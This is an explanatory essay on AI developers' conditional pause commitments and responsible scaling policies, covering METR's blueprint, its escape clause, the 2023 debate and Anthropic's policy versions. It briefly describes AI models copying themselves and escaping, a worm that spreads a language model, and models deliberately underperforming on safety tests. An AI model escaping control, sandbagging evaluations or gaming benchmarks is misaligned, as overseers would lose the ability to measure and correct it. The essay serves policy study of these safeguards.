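# Conditional pause commitments by AI developers, and what happens to them when rivals do not pause

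## What a conditional pause commitment is

A conditional pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop or delay the training or release of a model if a stated danger appears before stated safeguards are in place. The danger is usually something the model is able to do, such as coach a novice through making a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The promises come from frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most are part of longer policies on catastrophic risk, which have different names at different companies but are generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research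 organisation GovAI.

### Why a lead might be worth spending

A developer's lead is the time its nearest rival would need to match the developer's most capable model. A developer spends its lead when it uses that time for safety work instead of making its models more capable.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives an early version of the reason for making a pause conditional on what rivals do. Some of the work of keeping an AI system under control may depend on the details of that system, so it can't be finished until the rest of the system is built. Bostrom supposes that this remaining work takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do it and still be first, but one with a rival a few weeks behind may lose its lead, and whatever influence comes with it, to someone less careful. The more rivals there are close behind, the more likely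 it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards. Bostrom makes a similar point about safeguards that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large enough lead can use the safe version and stay ahead.

So the argument holds only if the lead is long enough, and leads are short. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for dealing with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals by how much time each would provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years and action by the US government one to three, while a leading company acting alone has two to nine months. Measurements suggest the lower half of that last range. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one index of model capability, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first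 for roughly a year after March 2023 and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This is only a rough guide to companies' leads, because a model can lose first place to a successor from the same company. In another comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026.

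A leading developer may also have reason not to use its lead to pause. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against the dangers that other AI systems pose, though he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Anyone who wants the leader to pause has to believe that using the months of its lead for safety work would do more good than using them for further progress, and that a rival catching up would not undo the benefit.

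### Why "when it gets dangerous" is not enough

Heads of AI companies were talking about pauses before any of them had put a commitment to pause in writing. In March 2022 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, whether the company had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he answered, according to the transcript in *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI*. He said that near what he called the "gray zone", it might be best to stop pushing performance, analyse the systems in minute detail and perhaps even prove things about them mathematically.

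Readers of the transcript quickly noticed gaps in Hassabis's answer. One asked whether he meant a pause at DeepMind or a pause everywhere. The same reader questioned why his signs of the approaching zone, such as a truly original idea or a new scientific theory that holds up, should be expected to appear early enough to leave time for the work. Another doubted that the decision would be his, and predicted that Google, DeepMind's owner, would ignore the company's safety committee once serious money was at stake. That prediction was speculation, but Hassabis's answer didn't rule it out.

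In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" as likely to be important, but did not specify any such juncture. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, there means a system generally smarter than humans.) The company also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. In September 2026, Pachocki made another vague statement, writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

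He may well mean it, but "as needed" leaves the whole judgement to the company at the moment when it has the most to lose by stopping. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a promise has been broken, because a developer that never slows down can always say the danger has not arrived yet. People also get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the trigger someone might have written in 2020, such as a model that behaves deceptively or feigns agreement with its training. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done everything on its list, and that companies should therefore pause now. This is weak evidence for a pause, because it is easy to invent a past trigger that fits present facts, but it is a better argument for writing the trigger down early.

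### The parts of a commitment

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes the general form, which he calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary to put them in place. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can accept the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year gets safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive agrees to little more than some testing. Karnofsky works through one example in detail, which shows how many separate decisions such a commitment involves.

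X is the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers the requirements. In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses it if it can advise a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He specifies in his notes that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that "a substantial chance" of success means something like more than 10 percent. Without such figures, two honest people could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold.

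Evaluations test whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they end up with a weapon, but nobody can run that, so testers mostly give the model easier tasks, such as questions on biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well isn't necessarily near it, since it could have memorised similar material. Testers can also underestimate a model by failing to find out what it can do with better prompting or tools. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the requirements apply once tests suggest that the threshold is near, before anyone has shown that the model has crossed it.

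The safeguards in the example must reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. They must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who has them run the model. Real policies have often been looser. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and safeguards but left which safeguards applied to which capabilities to be decided case by case.

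If the safeguards are missing, the commitment can require the developer to halt release, training, or both. Withholding a finished model loses sales but lets the developer keep building the next one, while halting training also gives up its lead. OpenAI's framework of the time used both measures in steps. If a model was still rated "high" risk after safeguards, OpenAI could develop it further but not release it. A "critical" rating stopped development too.

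A pause also needs a condition for resuming. Under an if-then commitment, the developer resumes once the safeguards are in place, however long that takes. For the most extreme capabilities, the pause could last indefinitely.

Some promises contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax or suspend the promise if competitors are not keeping a similar one. Karnofsky suggests wording that would let a company stop complying if someone who does not comply is close to building more capable models. He offers it as a partial answer to the danger that careful companies hold back while careless ones rush forward.

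The company itself usually decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, perhaps with its board involved or an outside auditor observing. It has an obvious incentive to find that the model is still some way short of the threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic acknowledged this incentive when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

Finally, a company can rewrite its own voluntary promise, and doing so shortly before the trigger would have the same effect as breaking it. The non-profit evaluator METR therefore recommended in its 2023 blueprint, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, that a policy include protection against rushed or opaque changes. OpenAI's chief executive promises in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. This gives outsiders an explanation but does not slow the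 change.

### Two kinds of condition

A pause commitment can depend on what the developer's own model can do or on what competitors are doing, and using "conditional" for both causes a good deal of confusion. A developer can test its own model, though imperfectly, but to judge a competitor it needs to know about models that the competitor may not have announced.

A unilateral commitment is a promise that holds whatever competitors do. "We will not release a model that can do X without safeguard Y" is unilateral, even though it is conditional on X. A competitor-contingent commitment applies only if competitors are behind or are taking adequate precautions themselves. Adding an escape clause to a unilateral commitment makes it close to competitor-contingent, except that the promise is in force until the company invokes the exception. Readers can easily miss this change. Anthropic's earlier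 policies had an escape clause in a footnote, which in Williams and Freund's view made all of the commitments conditional in principle, but many people took the promise to pause as binding.

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, contains one of the oldest promises in the field. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to the blogger Simon Willison (2026). It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI expresses concern about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", the company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical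 trigger.

A rival's progress triggers the OpenAI Charter clause, regardless of how dangerous OpenAI's own models are. The clause commits OpenAI to stop competing if a careful rival comes close to building AGI, whereas an escape clause lets a developer continue because a rival is close behind. If the leading project is reckless, OpenAI has promised nothing. The clause also lacks most of the parts described above. The Charter has no test for "value-aligned" and names nobody to apply one, and a company seems unlikely to volunteer that a competitor is both ahead of it and more deserving.

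OpenAI's principles of April 2026 contain no such clause. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) reported this to mean that the company is no longer prepared to step aside, though the new document does not expressly withdraw the old promise. Altman does expect "periods" in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which is again a pause with no stated trigger.

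### A test scenario

The following invented case is for comparing policies. Developer A is in the lead, and developer B is its nearest rival. In month 0, A's newest model reaches a dangerous capability for which A has no adequate safeguards, and building them will take nine months. B will reach the same capability in month 4 and release its model in month 6 without the safeguards.

| Month | Developer A | Rival B |
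|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches the dangerous capability and starts on the safeguards | Four months behind |
| 4 | Has five months of safeguard work left | Reaches the same capability |
| 6 | Has three months of work left | Releases its model without the safeguards |
| 9 | Finishes the safeguards | Has had its model on the market for three months |

A lead lasts until the rival matches the capability, whether or not the rival has released anything, so A's lead is four months. The safeguards take nine months, which leaves five months that the lead does not cover. B has the capability only in-house for the first two of those months. B's customers also have it for the last three, so A cannot keep it off the market by withholding its own model.

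Four months is a generous lead, since only GPT-4 has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for longer. The scenario uses nine months for the safeguards to create a conflict. If they took three, A could finish with a month to spare and would face no dilemma. The scenario also makes A's decision easier by supplying both dates. In month 0, a real developer would have to estimate its own engineering time and guess when a competitor's unreleased model will be ready, and an error of a few months in either could open or close the gap.

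## The 2023 blueprint and the argument over it

METR published its blueprint for responsible scaling policies, or RSPs, in September 2023, just after Anthropic's first policy. METR was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a research group led by Paul Christiano. METR credited Christiano with much of the idea's content and thanked Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Both men defended the idea publicly that autumn, mostly on forums where people who work on AI risk argue. Many readers there wanted an immediate halt instead.

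### What the blueprint asked for

An RSP, as METR defined it, specifies what level of AI capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protective measures. It also specifies when going on would be too dangerous until those measures improve. "Scaling" had a broad meaning here. It took in larger training runs, but also better tools, better prompting and better fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), since any of these can make a model more capable. METR wanted a good policy to have five components:

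- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would show, or strongly suggest, that further scaling is unsafe.
- Protections: the parts of the developer's current safeguards that are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for promptly catching early warning signs.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause further capability improvements if a model passes the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, and to treat any dangerous model it already has with enough caution.
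- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it carries out the policy, lets others verify this and criticise it, and avoids rushed or opaque changes.

METR phrased its 2023 blueprint as questions for the developer to answer and put sample wording in a separate guide. This allowed weak policies, because a company could answer the question about pausing without firmly committing to pause and still call its policy a responsible scaling policy (RSP).

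The blueprint illustrates the idea with a model that could help people build biological weapons. METR wrote that someone with enough expertise could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and the worry is that a language model could spread that expertise. The safeguards, against misuse and against theft of the weights, are much the same as in Karnofsky's later example, but METR set out a separate consequence for lacking each. A developer that couldn't prevent misuse would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. A developer that couldn't prevent theft would have to secure the weights as well as possible and develop no further models with such capabilities until its security was good enough. In this example, then, only weak security halts development. A developer with both protections could go on offering the model, which METR thought would probably be very useful for medical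 research too.

METR also considered a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems, which it called autonomous replication and adaptation. Terrorists or hostile states could turn such a model into a computer worm that tricks people and exploits software flaws. METR imagined millions of copies and saw some chance that shutting them down would be impractical if even a few people helped them. The developer would need security strong enough to stop outsiders from stealing the weights, and possibly to stop the model from escaping on its own. Without that security, the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or do both. METR allowed that society might one day cope with self-replicating models, perhaps because many other AI systems kept them in check.

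The indefinite pause was for more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so quickly produce AI with that potential. Adequate protection might then require advances in basic science, and METR thought nobody could predict how long those would take.

METR argued, as Karnofsky later did, that conditional promises should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. The whole claim depends on a condition METR added in brackets, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" METR conceded in the blueprint that the science of these evaluations was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warnings without constant false alarms. People who expect a single missed warning to be fatal, or who expect constant false alarms, have little reason to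 accept conditional promises.

The voluntary policies were meant to inform regulation. METR thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong first policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare and criticise the policies, companies would gain experience in following them, and regulators could draw on that experience and hire the people who had it.

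### The escape clause

METR saw that RSPs could increase risk if only cautious developers slowed down, so it suggested an escape clause. Under the clause, a developer that would otherwise have to stop may keep scaling "in some scenarios" if it believes other actors' continued scaling poses unacceptably high risks. It must first have exhausted other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it continues, it must work with governments on immediate limits that would affect every developer, including itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.

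That admission makes the clause more than a loophole. The developer has to say clearly that catastrophic risks are immediate and that its own systems are among the causes. A company that told a government this would give that government a reason to shut it down, and some of its staff might well leave, so few companies would do it as a pretext. METR also kept the duty to test for dangerous capabilities in force, and it expected developers to keep working on safeguards so that they would never have to make the admission.

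The other conditions are looser. A developer's own belief about its rivals is enough to satisfy the clause, and METR named nobody to check it. METR also gave no measure for "exhausted", and a company can nearly always arrange another meeting with a legislator or decide that further meetings are pointless. The list of people to inform leaves out the public. The developer also does not have to show that its own scaling would make anyone safer, even though it could be right that a rival is reckless and still add to the danger by racing against it.

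A year later, Karnofsky suggested much shorter wording in his Carnegie Endowment paper. It requires only that a rival who is not keeping similar commitments "is close to building more capable models than ours". He referred readers to METR for more detailed language, so he probably meant the short version as an illustration, not a replacement. But a company that copied it word for word would be making a very different promise.

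| | 2023 clause | 2024 clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival must be doing | Scaling in a way that the developer considers unacceptably risky | Coming close to a more capable model without keeping similar commitments |
| What the developer must try first | Every other avenue, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Nothing stated |
| What the developer must admit | Its own scaling is no longer safe | Nothing stated |
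| What stays in force | Testing, and work with governments on limits for all | Nothing stated |

A fast but careful rival gives the developer no excuse to continue under the 2023 wording, but gives it one under the 2024 wording if the rival has not made a similar promise.

In other respects the Carnegie Endowment paper was strict. In Karnofsky's worked example, a developer that cannot yet provide the safeguards should not deploy "or even store" a model with the dangerous capability. He also wrote that regulators could enforce if-then commitments, and that voluntary promises were a way to try out the terms. He thought the commitments were already helping companies plan, and quoted Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next set of requirements on time. This is Anthropic's own account, but the benefit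 it describes doesn't depend on any developer ever pausing.

### Why people who feared AI argued against pausing at once

Karnofsky defended RSPs, but he wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause AI development now if it were all up to him. He estimated a risk of somewhere between 10 and 90 percent that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with human ones, would end up running the world if people developed sufficiently advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. His ideal pause would be global and backed by regulation. It would cover general improvements in AI capabilities, algorithmic advances that contribute to them, and production of the chips most useful for large training runs. It would lift when developers could go a little further at negligible risk of catastrophe, then return before the next dangerous step, and the whole process might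 take decades. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Karnofsky held back from campaigning for this because he feared getting only part of it. If a temporary ban covered large training runs but not chip production or algorithms, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. If only some countries had a ban, researchers might move to the others. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that a moratorium enacted by US legislation on training runs larger than those of the day, with broad public support, would probably be good even before any international enforcement. He thought a pause based on executive orders would be bad if the next party in power was likely to overturn them, enforcement was patchy, and work on hardware and algorithms continued. He had little confidence in either judgement.

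He considered RSPs a "robustly good compromise" because they might win over people who would never support his pause. Some of these people found the risks farfetched, some expected safety work to keep up, and some cared more about the United States staying ahead of other countries. All of them might agree that certain findings would justify stopping, and they could add to the list later. One commenter on *We're Not Ready* replied, without giving figures, that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another, also without figures, doubted that the support would last once people saw what a long halt to hardware progress would do to jobs, share prices and companies such as Nvidia.

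Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, held a similar position. He thought that in an ideal world the safest action would be to pause immediately, but that current risk was low enough for a developer to continue if it had a good plan for detecting and reacting to danger. He also thought that a pause on large training runs in the West alone, without limits on new hardware, might push development into laxer jurisdictions and lead to faster growth later. A commenter disputed the claim about faster growth because AI Impacts, a research group, had found no historical analogues for it. The lack of precedents counts somewhat against Christiano, who did not estimate the size of the effect, but it is weak evidence about a new technology.

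Christiano thought a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut risk tenfold, because developers would probably see stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before anything catastrophic happened. A commenter on another copy of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the claim "wild" and argued that much of the variation in outcomes comes from how difficult the underlying problem is. Christiano offered the figure as a rough belief, without a calculation, and admitted that the remaining risk could still be large. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1 percent risk of extinction is not behaving responsibly.

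Evan Hubinger (2023) made the most direct challenge to pause campaigners in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, disclosed that he had helped draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it. They should therefore ask companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs, he said, because a demand to pause without one gives them nothing specific to enact.

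Hubinger then described how the plan might succeed. Developers can test whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought careful engineering could make such tests reliable. Nobody knew how to test reliably whether the model would try. Companies should therefore promise to stop at stated capability levels, and say explicitly that the safety standard for a model capable of taking over was still undefined. Governments would turn the promises into law. Meanwhile, researchers would learn to understand models' internal workings well enough to define that standard. If a company reached the dangerous level before they did, it would have to stop scaling and move its resources into that research.

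Hubinger also had political reasons. Companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they would agree to strict conditions more easily while those conditions applied only to later models. Once most companies had signed up, governments would know what to do about the few that hadn't. He also thought that early successes bring more influence, so a modest first step would not use up the support needed for a larger one.

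A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* replied that concrete requests are useful only if they are the right ones, and that people under pressure for results would fill in whatever was left unspecified with something that only looked like understanding. This is a serious problem for Hubinger's plan, because the entire safety standard for the most dangerous models still has to be filled in.

### Whether tests could carry the weight

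Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards at European and international standards bodies, criticised the framework in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He compared RSPs with practice in other dangerous industries, where an organisation first decides what likelihood and severity of harm are acceptable, then has to show that its actual risk is lower. American reactor designs, for example, must meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. An RSP starts with a capability threshold and doesn't state how likely a catastrophe would be below it.

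Campos questioned an example threshold from the blueprint's supporting material. A model would cross this threshold if it enabled most people with any life sciences degree to develop a bioweapon about as well as people with specialised doctorates could without AI. He asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10 percent of those graduates. Nobody can answer that without a stated level of acceptable risk. He likewise objected that "unlikely" in Anthropic's policy could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

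When he asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew about a model at Anthropic's next risk level, they put the annual chance of extinction several times above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent given the tests then available. Informal answers from acquaintances are poor evidence of the true risk, but they show that some informed people thought a developer could follow a policy exactly and still leave a danger that no other industry would accept. A supporter of RSPs replied under the post that he too thought the current policies insufficient, but that he cared about whether they would make better regulation easier to get later.

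Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was more concerned about what happens to a test once money depends on passing it. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a written dialogue, he accepted that one could roughly identify the scale of computing at which ordinary models become dangerous. But he argued that a company that must pass a safety benchmark before it can continue will keep adjusting its models until one passes, and that model may be no safer. His partner in the dialogue believed that good tests for dangerous capabilities were possible, even against a model that deliberately underperformed, but agreed that standards for moving forward were "very tricky". To both of them, deciding when to stop seemed feasible and much easier than deciding when it was safe to start again.

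People also disagreed about the name. Habryka complained that "responsible scaling policy" implies that scaling can be done responsibly and that a developer should normally continue. He proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would say when they would stop and when they would resume, so that others could criticise the conditions. His discussion partner preferred that term but noted that it left out the safeguards. Christiano conceded that the original name might be wrong, and Campos suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

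The quarrel over words reflected a distinction Habryka drew between a document that describes what a company expects to do and one that binds it. He thought companies would avoid making real commitments in a document they could not easily take back, and that this was why Anthropic had put off its most important decisions. His discussion partner guessed there was a 60 percent chance that Anthropic would supply the missing tests and safeguards within two years, assuming no model reached the next risk level in that time. Habryka roughly agreed, but he worried about the other 40 percent of cases, in which Anthropic would already have gained the support of people in AI safety through the policy but would never finish it.

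### Regulation, and the "white knight"

On 26 October 2023, a month after publication, METR edited its page, writing that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks and that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". METR explained in a note that readers had worried the page might give the impression that RSPs could replace regulation, or that conditional pauses could replace an immediate pause "if it could be achieved globally and reliably".

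METR made some quieter changes at the same time. It had originally called RSPs a pragmatic middle ground between people who wanted a moratorium and people who were not yet worried, and it now claimed only that they had broad appeal. It had also presented adopting an RSP as a reliable signal that a developer would recognise when scaling had become too dangerous. In the edited version, it called this an ideal and referred to the developer's likelihood of recognising the danger. These corrections were reasonable and removed much of what had annoyed the critics.

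By then most of the disagreement was about how voluntary policies would affect later laws. Christiano expected them to make effective regulation more likely, because they would show lawmakers what was feasible and make serious precautions seem legitimate. He wrote that he would have significant reservations about the whole project if he believed the opposite. Campos held nearly the opposite view. He argued that policymakers would struggle to judge the details that separate an extremely ambitious RSP from a misleading one, and that companies would push for the version that seemed to involve no trade-off between capability and safety. He also thought there would be little time to correct a weak law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the effect on legislation was the central question. He praised much of Anthropic's policy, but thought even a relatively good RSP would be unexciting if it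 replaced government action.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky answers that governments would treat company policies as a minimum if political support for regulation was strong. If support was weak, an industry standard that included conditional pauses would still be a major improvement on having none. His answer is less convincing for the intermediate case Campos feared, in which lawmakers are willing to act once and use that chance to pass a weak rule.

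The escape clause drew the harshest criticism. Campos called it the "white knight clause" because it lets a company that considers itself good race ahead to protect the world from bad ones. Every company considers itself good, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, and Meta and Mistral would say they were preventing a concentration of power. Campos thought the duty to inform the authorities would do little to deter companies, since a government so inattentive that a company had to step in would probably ignore the notice too. Mowshowitz thought a developer that chose to race unsafely should have to violate its own policy to do it. He thought this might even be right in a sufficiently extreme situation, but that the company should admit the violation and accept the consequences.

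A practical answer to Mowshowitz is that a company with no exception in its policy can still rewrite the policy without having to admit any danger. An exception that requires this damaging admission could be more honest, if the company actually used it.

Campos proposed an alternative in which a laboratory would promise to follow a set of adequate safety measures if all other laboratories above a certain size also committed to them, with reliable enforcement and government approval under competition law. This competitor-contingent commitment avoids the white knight problem, but it binds nobody until every large developer joins.

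### Later judgements

A reader who reviewed *RSPs are pauses done right* in early 2025 found it mostly reasonable but thought the title was wrong, because voluntary policies seemed unlikely to make companies pause on their own until they reached a reasonable level of safety. The reviewer thought "RSPs via (international) regulation are pauses done right" might be roughly true. The reviewer also thought the plan looked worse in light of later events. Anthropic had still not written requirements for the level after next, and the reviewer saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80 percent of companies if powerful AI was coming soon. Hubinger replied that government action was the second step in his plan and that he could hardly have stressed it more. The reviewer agreed that the post strongly emphasised regulation but still wanted it to say that voluntary RSPs would not be pauses done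 right.

The argument resumed in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Hubinger repeated that the theory behind RSPs had depended heavily on RSPs becoming regulation. He now considered that extremely unlikely, and agreed that people should put less weight on the theory. One participant told a longstanding critic of RSPs that the critic's view had held up better than his own.

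Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, instead concluded that political support for slowing AI down as needed had been much weaker than he had hoped. He thought this was an even stronger argument against campaigning for an immediate pause, which he had seen almost no support for. He also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. Some critics replied that political support depends partly on what AI companies and safety researchers ask for.

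The sceptics of 2023 doubted that voluntary promises would hold without a law behind them, and on that narrower question they have the better record. Their larger claim is harder to judge, because nobody knows whether putting the same effort into demanding an immediate slowdown would have produced a law either.

Karnofsky also now believes that the escape clause's language reflected an overestimate of both the political will for caution and how much tests would reveal. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A developer in this position can't honestly declare itself safe or make the announcement of immediate catastrophic danger that the clause would require.

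### The clause in the test scenario

The test scenario removes that uncertainty, because developer A's model is known to be dangerous from month 0. If the safeguard A lacks is security for the model's weights, a policy based on the blueprint stops A from developing more such models, and A's four-month lead over B starts to shrink.

If A knows in month 0 how close B is, it may already believe that B's scaling is unacceptably risky. But A has not exhausted the alternatives, so it has to pause and lobby for regulation. B reaches the capability in month 4, possibly without A's knowledge. In month 6 B releases its model without safeguards, and A can point to a public danger and half a year of advocacy. A decides whether this is enough. If a bill is still before the legislature, a strict reader would say A has to wait.

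If A invokes the clause in month 6, it must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is unsafe. In return it can resume scaling three months before its safeguards are ready. It may still be unable to sell the model it has been holding back, because METR wrote the clause for continued scaling and did not mention release. Most companies would probably rather finish the safeguards than make that admission to save three months. The clause would be much more tempting if the safeguards were three years away.

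The short Carnegie Endowment clause gives a different result, because A needs only to judge that B, which is not keeping a similar promise, is close to building a more capable model. While A is paused, B catches up in month 4 and can overtake it soon afterwards, so A could resume at about that point without lobbying or admitting anything. If A decides that a rival four months behind is already close, it can invoke the clause in month 0 and never pause.

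## Anthropic's first promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, after taking advice from METR and a week before METR published its blueprint. The company committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to make them safe. The promise concerned catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

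Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 (version 2.0), March 2025 (2.1) and May 2025 (2.2), before rewriting it in February 2026. It kept the promise to pause in all three revisions, but changed what would trigger a pause and what would excuse Anthropic from pausing.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built the policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each level in version 1.0 matched a degree of danger with a set of precautions.

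| Level | What the model can do | Precautions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously nothing catastrophic (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be useful in practice | Security against opportunistic attackers, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own | Weights that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal, and expert testers who try and fail to get dangerous help |
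| ASL-4 | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It promised to define ASL-4 and the tests for it before training its first ASL-3 model. It thought writing rules for much later systems straight away would be pointless, and compared the scheme to building an aeroplane while flying it.

The precautions included containment measures, for the danger of merely possessing a model, mainly that someone might steal it, and deployment measures, for the danger of its use, including by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could have to stop training if containment measures were missing, but if only deployment measures were missing, it just had to keep the model out of use.

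A model could reach ASL-3 through misuse or autonomy. For autonomy, Anthropic planned a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One of its five sample tasks was to write a worm that spreads a language model across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it crossed the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. The threshold was precise enough for two testers to agree on the result, but IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with British government guidance, objected that it was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. Anthropic later developed a similar doubt and stopped treating the threshold as a trigger for ASL-3.

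### What had to stop under version 1.0

Anthropic wanted to find out whether a model was dangerous before it finished training, so it promised to run tests every three months and whenever the model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a model of the same ability would have needed without any improvement in training methods. Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. If a model barely passed one round, its effective compute could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would still leave it below the dangerous level.

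If a model triggered the ASL-3 tests and the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If they were not ready, it had to pause training and determine whether the alarm was false. If it was, Anthropic could write better tests, update the policy and resume. If the model was close to ASL-3, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place. If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and its senior executives would decide whether to delete them.

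Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had during the pause. Anthropic dropped the financial promise from version 2.0 without noting the removal in the change log. In that version, it promised to prepare procedures for pausing and to "set expectations with internal stakeholders".

### The first year's lapses and the rules that replaced them

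On the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to the policy, the company reported in October 2024 that it had fallen short of the full letter of its own rules in four ways:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous rule required.
- It ran some tests without basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
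- It did not design its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay and the missing update look trivial. The weak tests are more worrying, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that they had greatly underestimated its models. The missing margin is the most serious problem for the policy's design, because the policy had relied on it to protect against overshooting, and Anthropic said its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence.

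In version 2.0, published alongside this review as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic accordingly extended the testing interval to six months, dropped the requirement for a sixfold margin and stopped prescribing particular tests. Its reasons were plausible, since teams working to a three-month deadline had been rushing tests they could have improved. But Anthropic had revised most of the rules it broke, and a reader could fairly wonder what would happen when it fell short of a more important requirement.

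Anthropic also made version 2.0 stricter by requiring staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they couldn't, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, even without a test result showing that the model was dangerous. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be a long period in which nobody could show that a model was near a threshold or rule it out.

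"ASL" now referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when each set applied. A model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023.

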